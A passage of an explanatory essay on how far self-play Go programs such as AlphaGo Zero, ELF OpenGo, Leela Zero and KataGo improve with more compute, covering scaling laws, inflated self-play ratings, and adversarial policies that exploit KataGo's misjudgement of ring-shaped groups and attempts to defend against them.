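| 1,000 | 97.8% | 660 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 880 | 158 |

The last tenfold increase in compute adds less than two percentage points to the win rate. It adds 220 points to the Elo rating, the same as the first tenfold increase, and far more strength than all the earlier increases combined.

Fogelson and colleagues build a general argument on this difference. They imagine two developers whose compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other, and ask whether the gap in performance eventually disappears. They call a measure "meek" if it does and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore meek, while Elo and Bradley–Terry strength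 are mighty as long as the power law holds.

Suppose one developer's compute grows tenfold every year, another's doubles, and both developers' programs start level with the fixed opponent. At the Connect Four rate, the first program wins 78% of its games against that opponent after one year, and the second wins 59%. After ten years, the first program is more than 1,500 Elo points ahead of the second and would lose to it about once in 7,000 games. Their win rates against the fixed opponent would then be almost 100% and about 98%, which makes the extra compute seem to have added very little.

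AlphaGo Zero's ratings show the same effect. Between days 21 and 40, its expected score against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, barely rose, from 99.84% to 99.98%. Over the same period, it went from being evenly matched with AlphaGo Master to winning 89 games out of 100.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that which of the two scales to use should depend on what the improvement is for. A chess program on a cheap phone can already defeat the world champion, so further gains don't help someone who wants an unbeatable opponent, but they matter a great deal to someone entering a tournament for chess programs.

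Even the rating scales that keep growing reach a limit in a game with a best possible strategy. Fogelson and colleagues write that Bradley–Terry strength "may be unbounded" in games where nobody knows that strategy, and in Hex and Connect Four it grew without slowing over most of the range. Once those programs played perfectly, extra compute added neither strength nor wins. By the paper's definition, any rating that levels off this way is a meek measure in the long run.

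### From small boards to full-size Go

All the training laws in this section come from games much smaller than Go. A Connect Four game lasts at most 42 moves, and a nine-by-nine Hex board has 81 cells, compared with 361 points on a Go board. The form of the law seems fairly robust, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws (2026)* also fitted a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute for programs that have no opponent, by comparing their scores as if they had played each other. But the slope varied more than threefold between Oware and Hex, so we can't infer the slope for Go from any of these games.

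Extending the laws also means assuming that the range of compute over which they hold grows with the game. On Jones's boards, each extra cell of width required seven times as much compute. Continuing from a width of nine cells to 19 would multiply the compute required by 7^10, or about 280 million. This is an extrapolation for Hex, and Go could need more or less, but it gives an idea of how much further strength might keep rising with compute on a full-size board before reaching perfect play.

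Ratings in Connect Four and Pentago rose steadily almost until the programs matched the solver, so steady gains with each doubling don't show how close a program is to perfect play. Researchers could check this in the small games by comparing the programs with a solver, but full-size Go has no solver. A plateau in Go could mean that the program is near perfect play, but it could also come from a network that is too small or from a training failure like the one in Oware.

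The scaling laws describe the best result from many networks, so they better predict the results of a series of new, larger AlphaGo Zero runs than the effect of continuing the original 40-day run. Even with new runs, steady improvement requires multiplying the compute each time. With the same hardware and network, using ten times the compute of DeepMind's longest run would take 400 days, and another tenfold increase would take about 11 years.

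## What happened when other projects trained for longer

DeepMind never resumed the 40-day run, and nobody else could because DeepMind never released the network. The closest substitutes for a longer run are programs that other people trained from scratch with almost the same method, in some cases for years. Their developers published the networks, so anyone can check whether later versions play better.

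Most of these projects not only trained for longer but also moved to larger networks or improved the method along the way. Gains from a better method are not evidence that AlphaGo Zero needed only more compute to keep improving.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook built ELF OpenGo as a public reimplementation of AlphaZero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a 20-block network that trained for 16 days, with 2,000 GPUs playing the games and eight more updating the network. It played about 20 million games and trained on 3 billion positions, roughly two-thirds as many games and half as many positions as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

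Before the main run, a prototype won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals, including Kim Ji-seok and Shin Jin-seo, then ranked third and fifth. The prototype ran on a single GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had no time limit.

The prototype then served as a fixed opponent for the main run. The new network matched it after about a million training steps, and by the end of the run, at 1.5 million steps, it was winning about 60% of their games, a lead of roughly 70 Elo points. Its strength varied widely from one version to the next, and cutting the learning rate didn't reduce the swings. Tian and colleagues took their final network from step 1.29 million and rated it about 150 Elo points above the prototype.

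The network and the method stayed the same throughout, so this run is the cleanest public test of longer training on the full board. The later part of the run added little strength. Tian and colleagues estimated that half as many steps at each of their three learning rates could have produced similar strength. They also continued to 2 million steps at a learning rate ten times lower, but training was unstable and improvement was minimal.

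They offered two explanations for the stall. The network might have learned all it could, or the low learning rate might have made successive versions so alike that their games lacked variety. In the second case, keeping a larger store of past games might have helped. Since they changed the learning rate and the length of training together, the extension can't show what another 500,000 steps at the old rate would have done.

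Tian and colleagues also found that extra compute has to go mostly into playing new games. Their system played about 13 games for each training step. When the ratio fell well below ten, training suffered, probably because the network was memorising the games it had.

The network's play in ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, improved only erratically. On a test set of 100 ladder positions, it got worse after each cut in the learning rate, then recovered, and it was still making mistakes late in the run. Searching four times as long reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. Human beginners learn ladders from a few examples, but Tian and colleagues suspect that this type of network has no natural way to represent a ladder and memorises particular cases instead.

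Training stalled before the network reached perfect play. The final network still gained about 200 points each time Tian and colleagues doubled its simulations, so search was still finding better moves, but the network was no longer learning from them.

The run also showed how misleading self-play ratings can be. Between steps 300,000 and 400,000, the network became weaker against a range of its other versions, but a rating based only on games between consecutive versions did not show the decline. Comparing versions every 25,000 steps instead of every 50,000 also produced a higher final rating for the same network.

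### Leela Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero in October 2017 as an open copy of AlphaGo Zero. According to its documentation, recomputing DeepMind's network would take an estimated 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so Pascutto asked volunteers to run self-play games on their own computers. Leela Zero started with a tiny network and ended with 40 blocks of 256 filters, the same size as AlphaGo Zero's.

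Leela Zero's progress had already slowed by January 2018. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, Aram (2018) blamed a bug that had made the first 800,000 games much less useful, but also expected the small network to reach its maximum soon. After that, the plan was to restart with a larger network that would have "more headroom to improve".

Moving to a larger network was difficult because larger networks are slower. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Leela Zero*, 20-block test networks were much stronger than the then-current 10-block networks when given the same number of simulations, but no stronger when given the same amount of time. The project therefore moved to 15 blocks first. When it later switched to 20, playing strength didn't rise immediately, but progress then continued, and the *Leela Zero progress thread* soon recorded two new networks, each of which had beaten its predecessor.

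The move to 40 blocks led to an argument in late 2018. In *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo*, hydrogenpi7 claimed that network 157, the last with 15 blocks, still beat the newest 40-block network when both had the same amount of time. Others replied that a 40-block network had beaten network 157 by 337 games to 63.

Both could have been roughly right. The 40-block network's 337–63 score is a lead of about 290 Elo points, in a match where each side ran the same number of simulations. On one user's machine, number 157 ran 1,510 simulations a second and the 40-block network only 520. That difference is about one and a half doublings, which would be worth about 310 points at ELF OpenGo's 200 points per doubling. On the same hardware, the smaller network's speed would therefore have roughly cancelled out the larger network's advantage.

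Forum members then ran matches at equal time. Network 191, with 40 blocks, beat network 157 by 8–2 in the first. Another user noticed that the games in a similar test of his own were nearly identical for the first 40 moves, which suggested that network 157 was misjudging one opening. When he started the games from a variety of openings, network 191 won only 33–29. The gap was clearer by network 200, which beat network 157 by 17–3 at equal time, according to a user called Vargo in *LZ's progression*. The larger network did become stronger at equal time, but only after months of further training.

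Some of Leela Zero's improvement came from outside its own self-play, because its training data included games played by ELF OpenGo's networks, which were stronger at the time. ELF's second public network beat Leela Zero's network 160 by 18 games to 2 at equal time, but *LZ's progression* later recorded a 19–18 result against network 213. Leela Zero had nearly caught up, using a network with twice as many blocks as ELF's and half as many simulations per move. Nobody knows how long that would have taken if it had trained only on its own games.

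Leela Zero's rating reached 13,400, but this is a poor measure of its strength relative to AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 5,185. The project calculated its rating by adding up each new network's lead over its predecessor, and Tian and colleagues found that this kind of rating is inflated.

Leela Zero eventually stopped improving with its 40-block network. According to a closing notice that Sigaty posted on the Life in 19x19 forum, the organiser planned to keep the server running until the end of January, and longer if the last cut in the learning rate "miraculously sends us improving again". The server closed on 15 February 2021. By then many volunteers had moved to KataGo.

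### How KataGo cut the compute

David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in February 2019. Like AlphaGo Zero, it started from random play and learned only from its own games. Its main training run took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. The resulting 20-block network won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used the same number of simulations, a lead of about 69 Elo points.

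Training KataGo took the equivalent of about 1.4 years on one GPU, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo. Wu's 50-fold saving is therefore relative to ELF OpenGo, not DeepMind's programs. Wu estimated that the saving relative to Leela Zero was at least tenfold. The 50-fold figure may overstate KataGo's advantage, since Tian and colleagues thought their ELF OpenGo run could have been about half as long.

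Most of KataGo's techniques get more information out of each game:

- **Mixing long and short searches.** The value network gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy network needs long searches that find better moves. KataGo ran a full search of up to 1,000 positions on a quarter of its turns and a quick one of up to 200 on the rest, and trained only on the turns with full searches. The average was 400 positions per turn, so KataGo could play about two and a half times as many games as with full searches throughout.
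- **Separating exploration from learning.** AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate the search's random trials of unlikely moves, even when the moves were bad. KataGo guaranteed each tried move a minimum number of simulations, √(2 × P × N), where P is its prior and N the total number of simulations. With a prior of 2.5% and 1,000 simulations, that is seven. It then removed those extra simulations from the training target unless the move had turned out to be good.
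- **Looking at the whole board.** Each layer of the earlier networks combined information only from neighbouring points. Some of KataGo's layers also calculate averages and maximums over the entire board, which helps with ko fights.
- **Predicting the opponent's reply.** KataGo never uses this prediction to choose its moves, but learning to make it improves the network.
- **Predicting who will own each point, and the final score.** A program that loses because it misjudged one corner normally learns only that it lost. KataGo also learns which corner it got wrong.
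- **Go-specific inputs.** Wu gave the network information about liberties, ladders and safe areas, some of which DeepMind had deliberately removed from AlphaGo Zero.

To measure each technique's contribution, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one technique each time.

| Technique left out | Elo points lost | Training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | 87 | 1.37 times as long |
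| Separating exploration from learning | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Looking at the whole board | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs | 161 | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, these factors give about a ninefold reduction in compute, with a factor of 3.6 from the four general techniques and 2.6 from the two that rely on knowledge of Go. Wu thought this was an underestimate, because some techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributed part of the remaining difference from ELF OpenGo to engineering.

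KataGo also saved compute by starting with a small network. Wu trained each larger network on the games the smaller one was producing, and switched to the larger network when its predictions had caught up with the smaller one's.

| Blocks | Finished on day | Games so far | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | −1,276 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | −850 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | −329 |
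| 20 | 19 | 4.2 million | +76 |

A larger network needs more compute per evaluation, and Wu also lengthened the searches after two days. With both changes included, the whole run used more than 200 times as much self-play compute as its first 18 hours. Its rating rose by 1,352 points, or roughly 550 to 600 for each tenfold increase in compute. That is close to the 500 points Jones measured in Hex, and few such figures exist for full-size Go. However, the network grew during the run, and every network was rated with the same number of simulations, so the larger ones used more compute per move.

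### The public run since 2020

Wu trained KataGo further in private runs until June 2020. On 28 November 2020, volunteers took over the training, starting from the best network of the last private run. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's latest networks had by then used the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the 19-day run.

By November 2026, KataGo's training site listed 1,520 contributors, 958 networks and 106 million games, more than three times as many games as in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. The volunteers were adding about 400,000 games a week. KataGo's network, training methods and search also changed repeatedly.

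| Date | Change | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | A 60-block network starts producing the games | Larger network |
| March 2022 | The search shares results between different routes to the same position | Better method |
| January 2023 | An 18-block network of a new design is about as strong as the 60-block one, and faster | Better method |
| May 2024 | A 28-block network arrives, slower but much stronger | Larger network |
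| March 2026 | A contributor trains a strong 28-block network with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, mostly on existing games | Better method |
| April 2026 | The company ZhiziGo contributes a wide 40-block network, trained with additional games | Larger network and more games |
| August 2026 | The run switches to transformers, the type of network used in language models | Better method |

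(Block counts are comparable only within a design, because the blocks introduced in 2023 contain more layers than the old ones.)

The March 2026 network comes closest to isolating one cause. The contributor trained it mostly on games that KataGo had already played, so its strength must have come largely from learning more from those games than the old networks had.

KataGo's rating was still rising in late 2026. On the site's November page, the newest network was also the strongest one with a reliable rating. As Wu explained in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, the site chooses that network by ranking each one on its estimated rating minus twice the standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty, so a new network can't take first place on a few lucky games. Another contributor to that thread noticed that the leading network's rating had fallen as it played more games. This is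 normal, because the network with the highest rating has probably been lucky so far.

In an April 2024 snapshot of the KataGo site, the strongest reliably rated network had trained on about 166 million fewer positions than the newest one. Both had 18 blocks, and the project moved to 28 blocks the next month. The older network's higher place could mean that the 18-block network was close to its limit, but the newest version may have played too few rating games to count as reliably rated.

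Between that snapshot and November 2026, the total number of games less than doubled, from 60 million to 106 million. In that time, the project introduced the 28-block network, the new optimizer, ZhiziGo's network and the transformers. The additional games must have contributed to KataGo's recent progress, but the changes of network and method probably contributed more. In September 2026, the developers reported that training problems were still holding the transformers back, and that fixing those problems should bring further improvements without additional compute.

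KataGo's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they may be slightly inflated. Each side also gets the same number of simulations, which favours large, slow networks. The site estimates that a network twice as fast gains 150 to 250 points when both sides have equal time.

### Jang's rebuild and the falling cost

In 2026 Eric Jang showed that building a strong Go program now takes few resources. He reports in his code repository, *AutoGo*, that his best model won 77% of its games against the 40-block network that KataGo had adopted in April, a lead of about 210 Elo points. That network was then among the strongest in public use. KataGo's transformers came later, so the result doesn't show that Jang's program is stronger than the current KataGo.

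Jang ran four machines with workstation GPUs on credits donated by Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power. He mentioned a cost of a few thousand dollars to Dwarkesh, but *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a summary of the interview, puts it at about $10,000.

The 77% is harder to interpret than Wu's results against ELF OpenGo, because Jang's documentation doesn't specify the number of games or how much each side searched. The repository includes a training loop that starts from scratch and uses only self-play, but the documentation doesn't state whether that loop produced the best model. Jang had trained earlier networks on games against KataGo. If the best model also learned from KataGo, it benefited from years of compute donated by volunteers, which its price doesn't include.

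Jang used AI coding tools for much of the work. He described experiments to Claude, Anthropic's model, which ran them, and he used the results to decide what to try next. In one mode, Claude adjusted settings on its own to improve a chosen measure, such as prediction error or the number of moves generated per second. Jang also found it useful to have Claude step through the training loop, stopping to comment whenever training became unstable. Claude was good at running and debugging experiments but weaker at recognising when to abandon a line of research, so Jang made that decision himself.

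For these reasons, the project is better evidence about cost than about longer training. Better methods, faster chips and cheaper programming have all made a given strength less expensive to reach. Better methods had a large effect even before coding agents existed. ELF OpenGo and KataGo both used Nvidia's V100 GPU, so faster chips did not contribute to the drop from 74 GPU-years to 1.4. Wu noted that by 2020 several people had used KataGo's code to reach strong amateur level in days on a single GPU.

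Training the strongest program still took a lot of compute, however. KataGo's 2022 networks took 15,000 GPU-days to train, or about 41 GPU-years, more than half of what ELF OpenGo had used. KataGo's developers used much of the compute they saved per game to play more games with larger networks.

### Where more training stopped helping

Leela Zero is the clearest case of a plateau that more compute alone didn't end. Volunteers kept supplying games and the network kept training on them, but according to the organiser it stopped getting stronger. ELF OpenGo's extension to 2 million steps also suggests such a plateau, but the extension was short and involved a change of learning rate.

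Neither program was near the limits of the game. In 2020 a 20-block KataGo network could reliably beat every Leela Zero network, including those with 40 blocks. *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* (2023) reported a match in which KataGo ran 50 simulations per move and Leela Zero's 40-block network ran 1,000. KataGo won 55–45. At 150 to 250 Elo points per doubling of search, a twentyfold difference is worth roughly 650 to 1,100 points.

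KataGo's 20-block result also makes it unlikely that Leela Zero stopped improving because its 40-block network was too small. KataGo's network learned to play better with half the depth, though it also had whole-board layers and extra inputs, so the two designs weren't equivalent. Leela Zero's method had apparently stopped producing useful corrections well before its network reached capacity. Far more games might still have restarted progress, but none of the volunteers' results suggest it.

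Some gaps in a program's knowledge also require different training games rather than more of the same. In 2019 Wu gave KataGo extra training on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. KataGo started self-play games from positions in the problem, without being told which moves human experts considered best, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. A program would practically never reach such positions in games that start from an empty board, however many it played.

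KataGo has not reached a lasting plateau since 2019, but its developers changed the network and method too often to learn whether it would have plateaued without those changes. Its history supports the idea that self-play can keep producing stronger Go programs when more compute is combined with better methods.

Leela Zero is the closer comparison for AlphaGo Zero, since it copied DeepMind's method and ended with a network of the same size. Its results suggest that the 40-day run would also have levelled off eventually if DeepMind had extended it without changing anything else. They don't show when, because the two programs never played each other, and Leela Zero's training had early bugs and used ELF OpenGo's games.

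## Weaknesses that more self-play did not remove

Most of the evidence that self-play programs keep improving comes from games between related programs. Such games can exaggerate progress, and they can't reveal a weakness that both sides share.

### Inflated ratings

In the 2017 question session, Silver explained why AlphaGo's handicap wins over its earlier versions may not show how strong it is against people. He said a program trained by self-play is "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself".

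A user called iopq described a small example in the forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*. On a nine-by-nine board, each generation of iopq's program won about 65% of its games against the previous one, yet every generation scored about 40% against KataGo. If those gains of 108 Elo points per generation had carried over to games against KataGo, a program that started at 40% would have reached 55% after one generation and 70% after two. According to iopq, each generation found a slightly better way to play an opening that its predecessor also used, which didn't help against an opponent that played something else.

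A program that cycles through strategies at rock-paper-scissors also gains rating points without improving. Suppose one version plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A second version that favours paper to the same degree scores 58% against it, counting draws as half a win. A third version that favours scissors scores 58% against the second, and a fourth that favours rock scores 58% against the third. Each 58% score corresponds to a lead of 56 Elo points, so adding up the three leads gives a gain of 168 points, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

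### When real games go in circles

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that real games contain cycles like this too, but mostly at middling levels of skill. In its picture of a game as a spinning top, height represents general strength, and width represents how many styles of play beat one another in circles at that strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near perfect play. It is also narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

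"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains enormous cycles, in which each program beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each program uses its first stones to encode an identification number. Both programs then look up the two numbers in a shared table that specifies the winner, and the other program deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one long cycle. Half a Go board has room to encode at least 1,000 binary digits, so there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 programs. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof doesn't show where cycles occur among players who are trying to win.

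Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs for each of several games, mostly by varying the depth and random choices of conventional searches. They played the programs against one another and sorted them into groups. The first group contained the strategies in the best possible mixture. They then removed those strategies and repeated the process to form each later group. Large groups indicate many cycles. In the games that people play, including Go on a three-by-three board, the groups were largest at medium strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

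In the wide part of the shape, a program that trains against only a few opponents can cycle through strategies instead of improving. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a simple learning rule and found that it cycled with small populations of opponents but nearly always reached the strongest strategies with large enough ones. A program needs fewer opponents near the top, and in a game without cycles it can keep improving by playing only its latest version. Search and a well-designed network may let a program start high enough to avoid most of the cycles, which would help explain why simple self-play worked for AlphaGo.

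But most of the programs in this study came from ordinary searches, and none was trained to exploit a strong Go program. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents they trained against.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a program that learns only to beat one particular opponent by finding its mistakes. The opponent was the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which stayed fixed during this training.

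The attacker's own network had only six blocks and started with random weights. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, with three main changes:

- It played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- During its search, it used KataGo's raw network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on any position, but not access to its weights.
- It started against an early, weak version of KataGo with no search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

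The first attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's raw network by getting the network to pass too early. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, KataGo needed to capture the attacker's stray stones before the surrounding territory counted as its own. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

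They repeated the training against the corrected program and got an attacker that didn't depend on the scoring rules. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimated at 14% of KataGo's compute, and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. The table shows its results against the original KataGo, with the attacker running 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
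|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 simulations. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

By the Elo formula, a 72% score would put the attacker 164 points above KataGo at its strongest setting. But over more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server, the attacker ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A member of the research team who was new to Go also beat it. A novice can therefore beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, as in rock-paper-scissors.

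This result doesn't fit the simplest version of the spinning top, where every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy below it. Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version that requires only that a higher group as a whole do at least as well as a lower one, so a weak player can still beat a particular strong one.

### The encircled group

The attacker wins by exploiting an error in how KataGo evaluates groups that form a ring. It first places a few dead-looking stones in an area KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring and captures it.

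In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo rated its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker started building its trap at move 20. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring-shaped group with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the group. In games like this, KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture. These errors resemble the delusions that AlphaGo had before its match with Lee Sedol, except that an opponent can now cause them deliberately.

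Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals in two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The signals were similar until one late layer, where a few of them differed sharply. Wu has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method doesn't work for large groups.

More search helps, but not reliably. Of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But attackers that trained against longer searches learned to set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while running a million simulations per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when they gave it a billion simulations for each.

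In self-play, both sides misjudge the ring, so neither has a reason to build one and rings rarely appear. Silver's argument that losses correct a program's errors holds only if those errors make it lose. Anthony had suggested that search protects a program in unfamiliar positions because an opponent usually falls far behind while steering the game into them. The attacker does fall far behind, but recovers by capturing one huge group.

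### Other programs and human attackers

The attack also occasionally beat programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo, both with enough search to play better than any human. A novice would normally have no chance against either program.

Human players can adapt the attack more easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on KGS, and won again after giving it nine handicap stones. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 simulations per move. Others reproduced the attack against ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

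Nobody outside DeepMind can test AlphaGo Zero for this weakness, but Wang and colleagues describe a separate study in which Finbarr Timbers and others attacked a copy of a close relative, AlphaZero, built from the original code. Their attacker won 90% of its games when the copy played without search, and 65% when the copy ran 800 simulations per move. With 800 simulations, the copy's strength was probably between that of a strong professional and slightly above the best humans. The result shows that DeepMind's method left exploitable weaknesses, though not necessarily the same one as in KataGo.

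Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, said in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke described players making chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. Ke had once said he would have little confidence against AlphaGo with three handicap stones, but he now thinks he would certainly have beaten it if he had known the trick.

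### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. He later added more positions, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against a KataGo network running 32 simulations per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the improved versions, the attacker won 47% of its games against a KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

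In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table includes the two earlier results for comparison. Each compute figure is the attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train its target.

| Target | Attacker's compute | Target's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
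|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, mid-2022, no defence | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same network | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
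| New transformer network | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

(The figure for mid-2022 is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's compute.)

Researchers also found a different attack on the December 2023 network. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier whole-board position, blocks the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but it worked less well against longer searches. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule prohibited.

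For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but not the latest one. They then trained a new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions. Using about 5% of the target's compute, it won 81% of games when the defended KataGo used 512 simulations per move but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence provided some protection. But the defended program had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points.

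The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. This might have fixed the problem if Wu's explanation was right. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer from scratch and estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move. The ring attack still worked after they trained the attacker further, and even the original attacker won 2.5% of its games when the transformer ran 512 simulations per move.

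*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combined convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe it as harder to fool than a purely convolutional network, but still vulnerable. These results suggest that KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 probably did not solve the problem by itself, though Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might.

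The researchers suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies it misjudges. They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, or against a varied population of opponents. Either approach could make good use of extra compute, but it would be a different method from AlphaGo Zero's. Finding attacks also takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences.

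### Ordinary strength and the worst case

These attackers are poor Go players, and their success doesn't mean that KataGo stopped improving. Its early networks overtook ELF OpenGo, which had played no part in their training, and AlphaGo Zero likewise overtook AlphaGo Master. The rock-paper-scissors effect may have inflated the gains measured in self-play, but it can't explain these results.

KataGo had another outside test in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against it with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. KataGo ran on four graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours plus overtime. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game after a slight mistake at move 90. In the second, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, and he avoided fights and won by 4.5 points, according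 to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026) reports that Shin won the match 2–1.

KataGo was evidently still much stronger than the best human in an even game, but the result supports Silver's warning about handicaps. AlphaGo Master could give three stones to the program that had beaten Lee Sedol and still win, while KataGo, a newer program, lost a match to a human after giving only two. The comparison is rough, because three games are weak evidence and Shin has trained with Go programs for years.

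The evidence that more compute helps is much weaker for worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's total training compute nearly doubled between mid-2022 and May 2024, from 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days. The compute needed for a successful attack rose from 2,200 to 3,700 GPU-days, so it stayed at about a tenth of KataGo's. The newer attack won less often against the same amount of search, 75% of the time compared with 97%. However, KataGo had also trained on ring positions during those two years, so this improvement may not have come from ordinary self-play.

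Go players who use KataGo to study normal games can mostly ignore the problem, since the positions it misjudges rarely arise unless someone aims for them, but it matters to anyone who needs a program that a much weaker opponent can't beat. Silver said in 2017 that perfect play was out of reach, "so there will always be weaknesses". By mid-2022 KataGo had played almost twice as many self-play games as AlphaGo Zero did in 40 days, and it still hadn't learned to save an encircled group. With a longer run, AlphaGo Zero could therefore have kept getting stronger against ordinary opponents while remaining just as easy to trap.

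## How much room for improvement is left in Go and chess

In a 2020 podcast interview, David Silver predicted that AlphaZero would keep improving with more compute. He said that a version run with "greater computational resources than we have available today" would beat the current one 100–0, that a larger run a couple of years later would beat that version 100–0, and that this would continue "indefinitely throughout at least my human lifetime". Silver introduced the prediction as a falsifiable hypothesis (Doggers, 2020, *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*).

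Bill Spight, a Go player who discussed the prediction on the Life in 19x19 forum, called it hype and too vague to falsify. Silver didn't specify how much more compute each new system would get, so a defender could always explain a 90–10 result by saying the compute hadn't grown enough. Spight also thought Silver was crediting the algorithm with gains that would come from faster computers. It's still possible to work out what a series of 100–0 results would require, and whether Go and chess have enough room for improvement to allow one.

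### Perfect play as a ceiling

Perfect play is the limit in both chess and Go, because both games have finitely many positions and rules that can prevent endless repetition. But Lantz suggests in *go lives* that the perfect strategy for Go may be beyond any physically possible computation, so programs may never play it perfectly.

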